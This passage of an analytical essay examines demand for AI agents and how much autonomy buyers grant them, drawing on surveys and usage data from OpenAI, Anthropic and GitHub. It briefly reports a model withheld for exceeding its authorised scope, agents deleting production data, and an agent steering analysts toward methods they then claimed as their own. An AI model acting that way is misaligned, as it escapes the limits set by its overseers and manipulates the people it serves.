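The wedding planner example is persuasive partly because planners are rarely good at settling family quarrels. A client who trusted one with her money and her relatives might ask for help with both. Grace allowed that a planner with a very good reputation for such things might change the conclusion. If buyers want narrow agents only because broad ones are incompetent, they will want broader ones as agents improve.

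Grace also suggested that if the pressure towards agency were weak, demand would mostly be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By number of users, most use in October 2026 was still of this kind, though the growth of coding agents counts against her picture. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Her point about buyers leaves a gap, since a single developer could build a far more goal-directed system even if nearly every customer preferred a middle level of agency.

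### Forklifts and services

In a 2023 response to Gwern's essay, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared a large pretrained model to a forklift for intelligence. By his estimate, developers spend 99.9 per cent of the computing on teaching the model to predict text, then add a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent. A model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but a system that learns by acting has to wait for the result of each action. Barak agreed that companies would build useful agents, and he didn't insist that a person always stay in the loop. He expected specialisation, with large predictive models supplying the intelligence and agents as thin layers on top.

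Many companies build agents this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, 14 of which ran off-the-shelf models without further training. But most of those models came from developers that had already trained them to act, so the adapter was no longer so light. Specialisation should also lead developers to keep separate models for talking and acting, but OpenAI built Codex's coding strengths into GPT-5.4. Anyone can also add a thin layer quickly, as AutoGPT's author did. Barak's argument explains where the intelligence comes from better than it explains why anyone would stop at a given amount of agency.

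Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in a 2019 report that advanced AI could arrive as a growing collection of services. One service might translate, another design circuits, and a third test the designs. Together, the services could eventually do whatever people had expected of a single superintelligent agent. Some would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any one system having that as its goal. In this picture, agents are one kind of product, used for bounded tasks, and progress doesn't depend on them.

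OpenAI's "research intern", which works on tasks that people assign, is close to what Drexler described. The products of 2026 fit his description less well. Each task still ends, but as OpenAI merges its products, the difference between one service and another is increasingly a set of permissions that a user can change in a moment.

### Control as a decision

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations keep control of it, and they expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. In a guide to the essay that September, in their newsletter of the same name, they called this view "as much a prescription as a prediction", which makes it hard to test. If people do lose control of their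 agents, Narayanan and Kapoor may have been wrong, or people may have ignored their advice.

They also wrote that controlling AI without first solving alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects exactly this, as well as the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal". The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological risks, according to the pair's reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

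Narayanan gave a more practical reason for keeping control in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks. If these are always the same tasks, a firm can hand them over and stop checking them, but if every task has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the firm has to check them all. The agent benchmarks his team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score. When the team measured reliability separately, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points across models released over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply. He argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and doing high-stakes work.

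He also divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something its makers can answer for. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with, so by Amdahl's law an agent that did it instantly would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. Programmers keep control because the other two-thirds needs them, but any further speed has to come from handing over some of the deciding or delivering. Narayanan warned against the temptation to prompt an agent and leave it to do the job, which he thinks will lead people to give up control gradually. Grace expects buyers' own interests to restrain agency to some extent, while Narayanan thinks keeping control will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

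### Ten steps, then a person

The best evidence that buyers limit their agents comes from a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews. Of the 306 people surveyed who build agents, 86 had systems in use or on trial. Among those who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 per cent said at most ten and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps.

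Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works alone within each stage but can't change their order. Another diagnoses faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers but can't change anything itself. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with strict automatic checks.

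These companies wanted results, and 80 per cent of respondents built their agents to raise productivity. Of those who had compared alternatives, 83 per cent preferred the agent to ordinary software or people. So they chose some agency over none but kept it under close control, much as Grace would expect.

Their reasons give her argument less support. Thirty-eight per cent ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, while 17 per cent put compliance first and 3 per cent put governance first. If teams keep runs short mainly because models are unreliable, they will allow longer runs as the models improve. Pan and colleagues think human oversight may last as a deliberate design principle, but they collected their data between April and November 2025, too short a period to show whether it will. They recruited partly through their own professional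 networks and warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. They also asked the people who build the systems, who may want somewhat different things from the people who buy them.

### Agents in name only

An agent that follows five fixed steps is close to ordinary automation, and some products sold as agents have even less agency. The consultancy Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for the rebranding of existing assistants and chatbots that have no substantial ability to act. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. The figure is a judgement by a firm that sells advice to technology buyers. But Pan and colleagues also cite academic work by Shome and colleagues (2026), who studied agents' marketing materials, tested products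 with users and found gaps in what the products could do.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) was still warning buyers of supply-chain planning software about conventional automation labeled as agentic. It added that any vendor promising fully autonomous planning before 2027 was overstating what was possible.

Vendors who relabel their products as agents make the shift to agents look larger than it was. Relabelling also gives some support to the idea that buyers care about results. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said that many uses sold as agentic don't require an agent, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. A customer whose invoices go out on time may not mind that a fixed script sends them. Yet vendors relabel products because they expect the word "agent" to help sell them, which would be odd if buyers were indifferent to agency.

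Gartner (2025) also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. In October 2026 that deadline was more than a year away, and there was no public count of cancellations. Even if the forecast proves correct, it will be weak evidence that buyers want control, because only one of the three reasons concerns it. A firm that drops an agent because it costs too much may still have been happy to let it act alone.

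### How limits loosen

Even if every buyer wants a limited agent, the limits can move. Suppose the owner of a small firm can give a bookkeeping agent one of four levels of permission, with these hypothetical monthly figures:

| What the agent may do | Value of time saved | Owner's expected losses | Owner's net gain | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft invoices | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
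| Also send them | $300 | $50 | $250 | $10 |
| Also pay suppliers | $450 | $150 | $300 | $80 |
| Also negotiate contracts | $500 | $400 | $100 | $300 |

The owner does best if she lets the agent pay suppliers and stops there, which is the middle of the range, as Grace predicts. If she also counted the harm to others, she would stop at sending invoices, where the total gain is $240 instead of $220. Grace also says that buyers will probably choose more agency than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

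Suppose a better model removes nine-tenths of the losses. Paying suppliers is then worth $435 a month to the owner and negotiating contracts is worth $460, so she delegates one level further, and she may go further still with the next model. Her attitude to risk has not changed, and she never wanted an agent with goals of its own.

The figures also depend on her knowing what she is losing. She can count the invoices that go out, but she may never learn that the agent accepted a poor price or kept a password it no longer needed. If she noticed only a tenth of the losses from the original, unimproved agent, letting it negotiate contracts would also seem to gain her $460. She would make the same choice, although her real gain would be $100, no more than she got from the drafts. Real buyers can also be slow to discover errors. The insurance team in Pan and colleagues' study learned of them only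 through later financial losses or held-up approvals. Good records make such losses easier to notice if someone reads them.

If buyers value control for its own sake, the autonomy they give agents should level off even where mistakes have become rare. A business owner would keep approving her agent's payments herself after a year without a wrong one. If she stops, she was only guarding against errors, and she will keep loosening her limits as long as agents improve.

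Products that overstep should also lose sales, but there is little evidence of that so far. Narayanan said many companies that rushed to automate are discovering the limits, costs and even legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes production data, but he named no product that had lost customers over it. OpenClaw spread even though it could run any command on its owner's computer. OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026 after it exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests, so customers never had the chance to refuse it. No leading company has openly sold an agent that pursues goals of its own. Meta's Muse, which suggests ideas without being asked, is a small step in that direction, and whether people keep paying for it will be some evidence of how much initiative they want.

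## Who uses agents, and for how much of their work

Agents have begun to displace chat by volume of text, though barely by number of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage records, found that fewer than one in a hundred people with personal ChatGPT accounts used the Codex agent in June 2026. Yet Codex produced about a sixth of all the text that OpenAI's models wrote for personal accounts.

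### One product, three groups

Johnston and colleagues treated ChatGPT as the chat assistant and Codex as the agent. They compared the two among people on personal plans (free or paid), people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI staff. The figures below are for June 2026.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
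| Business and enterprise accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | about 98% | 99.8% |

For the first two groups, an active user is anyone who had used either product in the previous 28 days. The 98 per cent comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026), which put the share at roughly 40 per cent in August 2025. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reported that the share among business customers was just above zero that August.

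Only OpenAI has records like these, and it also sells the product. All six authors worked for the company, two of them as paid contractors, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was one of the reviewers. No outsider has verified the numbers. The shares in the table need only counts of accounts and tokens, but much of the rest of the study relies on language models that classified users' requests so that no researcher had to read them. The researchers checked this classification only in places. In a small sample of employees, for example, it labelled more than 90 per cent of engineers as developers.

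Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, it would be much the same wherever people can use the same model. The large differences in adoption between groups suggest to them that it also depends on whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and whether anyone is there to review the results. This is a good argument against explaining the shift by capability alone. But the groups also want different things, and someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has no task to delegate.

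OpenAI's staff show how far agent use can go when it costs the user almost nothing and colleagues can help. In August 2025 the average OpenAI worker still produced less than 10 per cent of their tokens with Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Engineers adopted it first. Among legal and recruiting staff, the share was close to zero in January 2026, reached about 20 per cent by early April, and rose to about 75 per cent within a month. OpenAI was running a campaign to spread Codex at the time, so the rise is weak evidence of what lawyers elsewhere would do unprompted.

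### The average engineer and all engineers together

The average engineer on a business account produced 26.8 per cent of their tokens with Codex, but all such engineers together produced 88.3 per cent of their tokens with it. The average is lower because it counts every engineer equally, including the many who never open Codex, whereas the combined share mostly reflects the heaviest users.

Suppose seven engineers out of ten only chat and produce 1,000 tokens each, while the other three only use Codex and produce 17,000 each. Codex's share of tokens averages 30 per cent across the ten engineers, because it is 100 per cent for three of them and zero for the other seven. But Codex produced 51,000 of the 58,000 tokens, or 88 per cent.

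The same gap exists at a lower level among legal staff, where Codex wrote 1.9 per cent of the average user's tokens but 17.6 per cent of all users' tokens combined. Agents can therefore write nearly two-thirds of the text in companies even though more than four in five OpenAI users there never use Codex.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much more text a Codex user generates. Let $u$ be the share of active users who use Codex and $s$ be Codex's share of output tokens. The ratio of Codex tokens per Codex user to ChatGPT tokens per active user is then

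$$R = \frac{s/u}{1-s}$$

For business accounts, $s$ is 0.633 and $u$ is 0.173, so $R$ is about 10. For personal accounts, the study reports only that $u$ is below 1 per cent, which puts $R$ above about 20. If $u$ were 0.7 per cent, $R$ would be about 28.

The formula divides ChatGPT's tokens by the number of people active on either product, which slightly overstates the ratio. In the extreme case where no Codex user on a business account ever opened ChatGPT, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 8.

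An agent can produce ten times as much text without doing ten times as much work. One that misreads a failed test and tries again writes more than one that gets the repair right the first time. Agents also write the searches and test commands that a programmer using a chat assistant would type herself. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* similarly acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

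Companies differ in their use of AI as much as their employees do. OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output tokens per active user. The top tenth produced 2.6 times as many as firms in the middle of the ranking in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June. The June gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3. Ranking firms by tokens guarantees some gap, and the top tenth can contain different firms each month, but neither fact explains why the gap tripled. OpenAI says many ordinary firms still mostly use simple chat assistants. If competition is forcing all firms to adopt agents, the heavy users should be winning customers from those firms, but token counts don't measure that.

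Heavy users also tend to run more agents at once. In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Inside the company, only 10.7 per cent ran just one at a time, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. An employee at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents in parallel.

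By October the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 of agent computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing. The choice was hypothetical and these people help build the product, so their answers may be too high. Still, few companies outside the industry would give answers nearly as high if 83 per cent of their AI users had not yet tried an agent.

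### Longer requests

People have also been asking Codex for bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of its individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, and in May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request that would have taken an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent.

The time estimates came from a small language model, gpt-5-mini, working from requests by a random 0.1 per cent of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. To test it, Johnston and colleagues had it estimate how long people would need for 1,000 puzzles from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the puzzles' difficulty scores. The model can therefore tell hard puzzles from easy ones, but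 contest puzzles are self-contained, so the test gives little assurance that it can tell an eight-hour job from a four-hour one in a messy project. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

Counting people who sent *at least one* long request can also overstate the change, since someone who sends more requests of every kind has more chances to include a long one. Suppose each request always had the same small chance of being an eight-hour job, and only the number of requests grew. To raise the share from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many, because

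$$\frac{\ln(1-0.256)}{\ln(1-0.021)} \approx 14$$

It seems unlikely that typical users became that much busier in five months, so the requests themselves probably grew longer.

OpenAI found that by the autumn, agents in its own research work completed, without help, 35 per cent of tasks rated at four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, so the later tasks may not match the earlier ones.

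### Asking and doing

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, found that "asking" made up nearly half of all prompts, a larger share than "doing". The Codex study, which Chatterji co-wrote, summarises these results. People came to ChatGPT largely for information, learning, writing and practical guidance, while Codex users mainly hand over work, such as finding a bug, configuring an application or drafting a document. The 2025 paper describes chat before most people had an agent to compare it with, so it can't show whether people who used to ask have started delegating or whether Codex attracted people who already had work to hand over.

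The work people hand to agents is still mostly technical. In a sample of more than 10 million business messages, OpenAI found that coding and operating systems or agents made up nearly three-quarters of agent messages, while writing remained the most common use of ChatGPT. Agent use also appears to be spreading to less technical departments. Between February and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments, which started from almost nothing, and fivefold in engineering. In June, Codex still wrote only 1.9 per cent of the average legal user's tokens.

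Johnston and colleagues also report that the number of non-developers on personal accounts grew 137-fold from August 2025 to June 2026. They classified each user by requests made in the 30 days before 11 June. If this excluded people who had already quit from the earlier counts, those counts are too low and the growth is overstated.

Two studies of Perplexity, an AI search company, cover agents that began outside programming. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that early users of its browser agent used it for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. This range is much wider than Codex's, which suggests that programming dominates OpenAI's data partly because of the product people were using. Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's ordinary search with Computer, its more autonomous product, on matched tasks. According to the Codex study's summary, Computer did substantially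 more of the work, cut completion time and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Saving time on the same task would support the demand view, but people who choose the more autonomous product may be better at delegating.

The line between chat products and agents is also less clear than the shares in the table suggest. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns used at least one external tool. (A turn is one request and the system's response to it.) About two-fifths of the turns that the study counts as agent use therefore involved no external tool, while ChatGPT searched the web or ran code in 21.9 per cent of its turns.

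Most tool use probably happens in ChatGPT because it has so many more users than Codex. ChatGPT accounts for more tool-using turns if it handles more than about 2.75 turns for every Codex turn. In early June it had roughly 180 times as many weekly users, so the average Codex user would have needed to send about 65 times as many requests as the average ChatGPT user for Codex to account for more. Tool use is a poor measure of agency, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, but when ChatGPT searches ten websites and assembles a comparison, it is acting more like an agent than the chat label implies.

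### Open-source projects on GitHub

The GitHub study is a partial check by researchers who don't sell agents. Robbes and colleagues estimated adoption at 22 to 29 per cent, looking only at fairly serious projects with at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 recorded changes and recent activity. The lower estimate is based on visible traces of agent use. The higher one, which they call a very rough approximation, assumes that agents' changes are hidden about as often in projects without agent files as in projects with them.

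In the median project with visible agent-assisted changes, agents contributed to only 6.7 per cent of all changes since adoption. About 5 per cent of projects credited agents with most of their changes. Developers can turn these credits off, so the real shares are probably higher. The median agent change added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a person's, so agents' share of lines would be larger than their share of changes. A few heavy users stand out, as they do in OpenAI's data, although the researchers, agents and unit of measurement differ.

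Large projects were more likely than small ones to have agent files but relied on agents for a smaller share of their changes. Young projects were the most likely to have agent files and relied on agents for the largest share of their changes. In the youngest tenth, about a year old or less, 26.4 per cent had agent files, against 8.0 per cent in the oldest tenth. But the youngest tenth made up only about a fifth of the projects with agent files. Most adopters were existing projects that changed how they worked, the kind of change Levins and Lewontin called transformational. Selection in the strict sense, in which new projects built with agents replace old ones built without them, can explain only a small part of adoption.

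Adoption sped up when Claude Code came out in February 2025 and again in May, when OpenAI, Google and others released agents. It slowed between September and December, then rose sharply in early 2026. Robbes and colleagues note that the recovery is consistent with the release of more capable models in late 2025. Their curve records the first sign of an agent in each project, so it can't fall when a project stops using agents.

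Companies that sell agents differ in how much they use them in their open-source projects. Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, had agent files in 25.8 per cent of its 938 projects, while Google had them in 9.9 per cent of its 629. The average among the 20 largest organisations was 17.2 per cent, against 12.1 per cent for all projects. Selling an agent may encourage a company's own programmers to use it, but Google's figure suggests that this doesn't always happen.

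### How fast agents are gaining on chat

The rate of selection between agents and chat is the growth rate of agent use minus that of chat use. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the five months from 1 January to 1 June 2026. ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion by late September, roughly seven months later. The first of those figures comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) and the second from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The difference between the monthly growth rates is

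$$\frac{\ln 5}{5} - \frac{\ln(1.2/0.9)}{7} \approx 0.322 - 0.041 = 0.281$$

The ratio of Codex users to ChatGPT users doubled roughly every two and a half months ($\ln 2 / 0.281 \approx 2.5$).

The mismatch between the periods has little effect on the doubling time. ChatGPT was growing so slowly by comparison that assuming no growth at all in the first half of 2026 would only lower the doubling time to about 2.2 months. The starting number for Codex matters more. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) gives about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year and more than 5 million in early June, which would cut the doubling time to about 1.8 months.

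Codex's growth was also uneven. Fortune (2026) reported 1.6 million weekly users in early March, more than triple the number before OpenAI released a stronger model a month earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports 10 million weekly users, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it also covers ChatGPT Work.

These numbers exclude Claude Code, Codex's largest rival. According to Huxiu, Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first three months of 2026. Someone who asks ChatGPT questions but writes software with Claude Code appears in OpenAI's data only as a chat user. If she switches to Codex, she adds to the measured growth of agents even though she was already using one. Some of the fivefold growth may therefore come from people switching between agents rather than from chat to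 agents.

Many people also use both products, and both kinds of use were growing. So agents gained on chat without drawing people away from it, like Lewontin's two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they could use. Among OpenAI's staff, however, Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for work.

There is little reason to expect the ratio of agent users to chat users to keep doubling every two and a half months. The first 10 million agent users probably included the people with the most work to delegate, and adoption on GitHub has already slowed once and recovered only when better models arrived. If the ratio was one to a hundred in July 2026 and did keep doubling at that pace, agents would have as many users as chat in about 17 months, near the end of 2027.

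Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing. In December 2026 OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users, about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It also announced then that subscribers to its $20 plan could use dots, personal agents that run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without a prompt. OpenAI did not say whether people without a subscription would get them. Dots are on by default in enterprise workspaces, so later counts of people with an agent include employees who never chose one.

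## How much autonomy users grant

Agent users differ in how much they let their agents do alone. One programmer has hers ask before every command, while another lets the agent run and reads the result an hour later.

The four views predict different patterns in how much autonomy users grant. If customers chose agents, then as the same users gain experience, they should change their settings to give agents more freedom. If developers pushed agents, autonomy should rise when a company changes a default. If competition is the cause, people should stop checking wherever checking slows the work, even when they would rather keep checking. If buyers want results but also want to keep control, autonomy should rise only as far as the stakes of the work allow and then level off.

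Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own agent, Claude Code. Outside data are scarce and match Anthropic's on only some points.

### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and its programming interface (API), which other companies use to connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it sees individual actions that it can't reliably link into sessions.

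The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started work until it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At the typical four turns a session, a user would see a turn that long about once in 250 sessions.

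The length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases. If capability alone set that length, it should jump with each release. A steady rise better fits gradual causes, such as users' growing trust and Anthropic's daily product improvements. This inference is reasonable but weak, because the curve is a seven-day average, which blurs any jump, and users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

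The 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends on who else is using the product. Suppose ambitious users account for 1 per cent of all turns, a tenth of their turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If everyone else's turns double in number, the percentile drops to the length that a fifth of the ambitious users' turns exceed, although no one has changed how they work. Something like this may have happened after mid-January, when the longest turns got somewhat shorter while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Because the longest turns come from a few users, they can't show whether the typical user has become more trusting. The steady median suggests either that the typical user hasn't or that the arrival of new users is masking the change.

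Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers a partial outside check. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software companies, measured Claude Code sessions at its customers. The median was one minute, the lowest value its method can record, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The two companies define a turn differently, so the 94 minutes doesn't show that autonomy doubled after January, but both found that nearly all runs are short and a very few are long.

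The sources disagree about the effect of model releases. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 within weeks, by late April. The spike may have occurred because the first people to try a new model are the ones with the longest jobs.

Running time also overstates how much work people delegate. One agent in a small sample ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes that produced nothing. Leaving an agent to wait takes little trust. The longest turns yielded no more commits (saved changes to the code) per minute than the shortest nine-tenths. Jellyfish Research calls them more productive because they yielded about 20 times as many commits, but they also ran more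 than 20 times as long. Any saving was in the programmer's attention.

Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion from its figures, that models could handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argue much the same. All three companies earn more if customers delegate more. Anthropic bases its case partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. But a user who needs the work right nine times in ten has to delegate shorter tasks, and isn't being too cautious by doing so.

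Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence that users grant agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these users build the product, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

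During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who wanted it to run freely had to switch approvals off. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. This is the best support in the autonomy data for the view that customers chose agents, because users had to make the change themselves. Very experienced users still kept some approvals on in more than half of their sessions.

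Those 750-session users are unusual. The sample covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the rise may also come from cautious users leaving. If a fifth of new users always switch approvals off, the rest never do, and five in eight of the cautious ones leave before their 750th session, the share switching approvals off rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. That is consistent with the rise, though an experienced developer can be new to agents.

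Experienced users also interrupted more, cutting Claude off in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. People who approve every command have little need to interrupt. Interrupting 9 per cent of turns is still much less checking than approving every command. Some interruptions weren't checks. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more help.

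Claude stops itself more often than users stop it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. Developers therefore set part of an agent's autonomy during training, regardless of how much its users would allow.

Claude rated almost a million single actions in companies' API data, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person in the loop. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67 per cent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. On the control view, people should watch the difficult work most closely, but approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

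Stakes seem to matter more than difficulty. On scales from 1 to 10, routine computer system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. This is what we would expect from Grace's argument about limited agency. But nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are easy to undo, so the low average risk partly reflects the fact that software engineers adopted agents first.

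Since August 2026, the rate of automatic approval in Claude Code has no longer measured what users choose, because auto mode became the default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those that are destructive, can't be undone or reach outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on other plans.

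That is a clear case of developer push, since the new default reached many people who had never asked for it. But most of them had already stopped using the control it replaced. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were surely harmless. But when Anthropic slipped a plainly dangerous command into a coding exercise for about a thousand paid testers, most approved it, while the classifier blocked most of the same commands. The testers had no project to lose, so programmers at work may do better. Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

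### Who plans and who executes

Users check plans much more closely than commands. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests, according to ITmedia.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In the sales-tax repair, the programmer decides that the discount comes off before tax, and the agent decides which file to edit.

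Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, close to the ten-step limit in Pan and colleagues' survey. The agreement is some corroboration because the survey didn't use Anthropic's records, though it covered agents built for many other jobs. The average rose to about 16 actions when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

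People who knew the subject delegated more per prompt. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Much of that gap arose because experts chose different tasks. With the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 per cent more actions, or about 1.4 times as many at the top of the scale as at the bottom ($1.09^4 \approx 1.41$). Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level and above. People have more reason to delegate when they can say exactly what they want and tell whether they got it.

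The study covers only sessions with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, in which a program or schedule starts the agent, and called it a substantial share of activity. If any users have stopped making day-to-day planning decisions, they would be most common in non-interactive use.

Even with a person at the keyboard, it may not be clear who made a decision. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four choices between two defensible methods. For each choice, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. An analyst was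 72 percentage points more likely to choose a method when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

More than half the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A model reading transcripts of such sessions might attribute the decisions to the analysts, because they confirmed them. The 70 per cent figure for planning may therefore include many decisions that people approved but didn't make. The analysts risked little by deferring in this trial because both options were reasonable, and they might have resisted a bad one.

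### Handing over and staying involved

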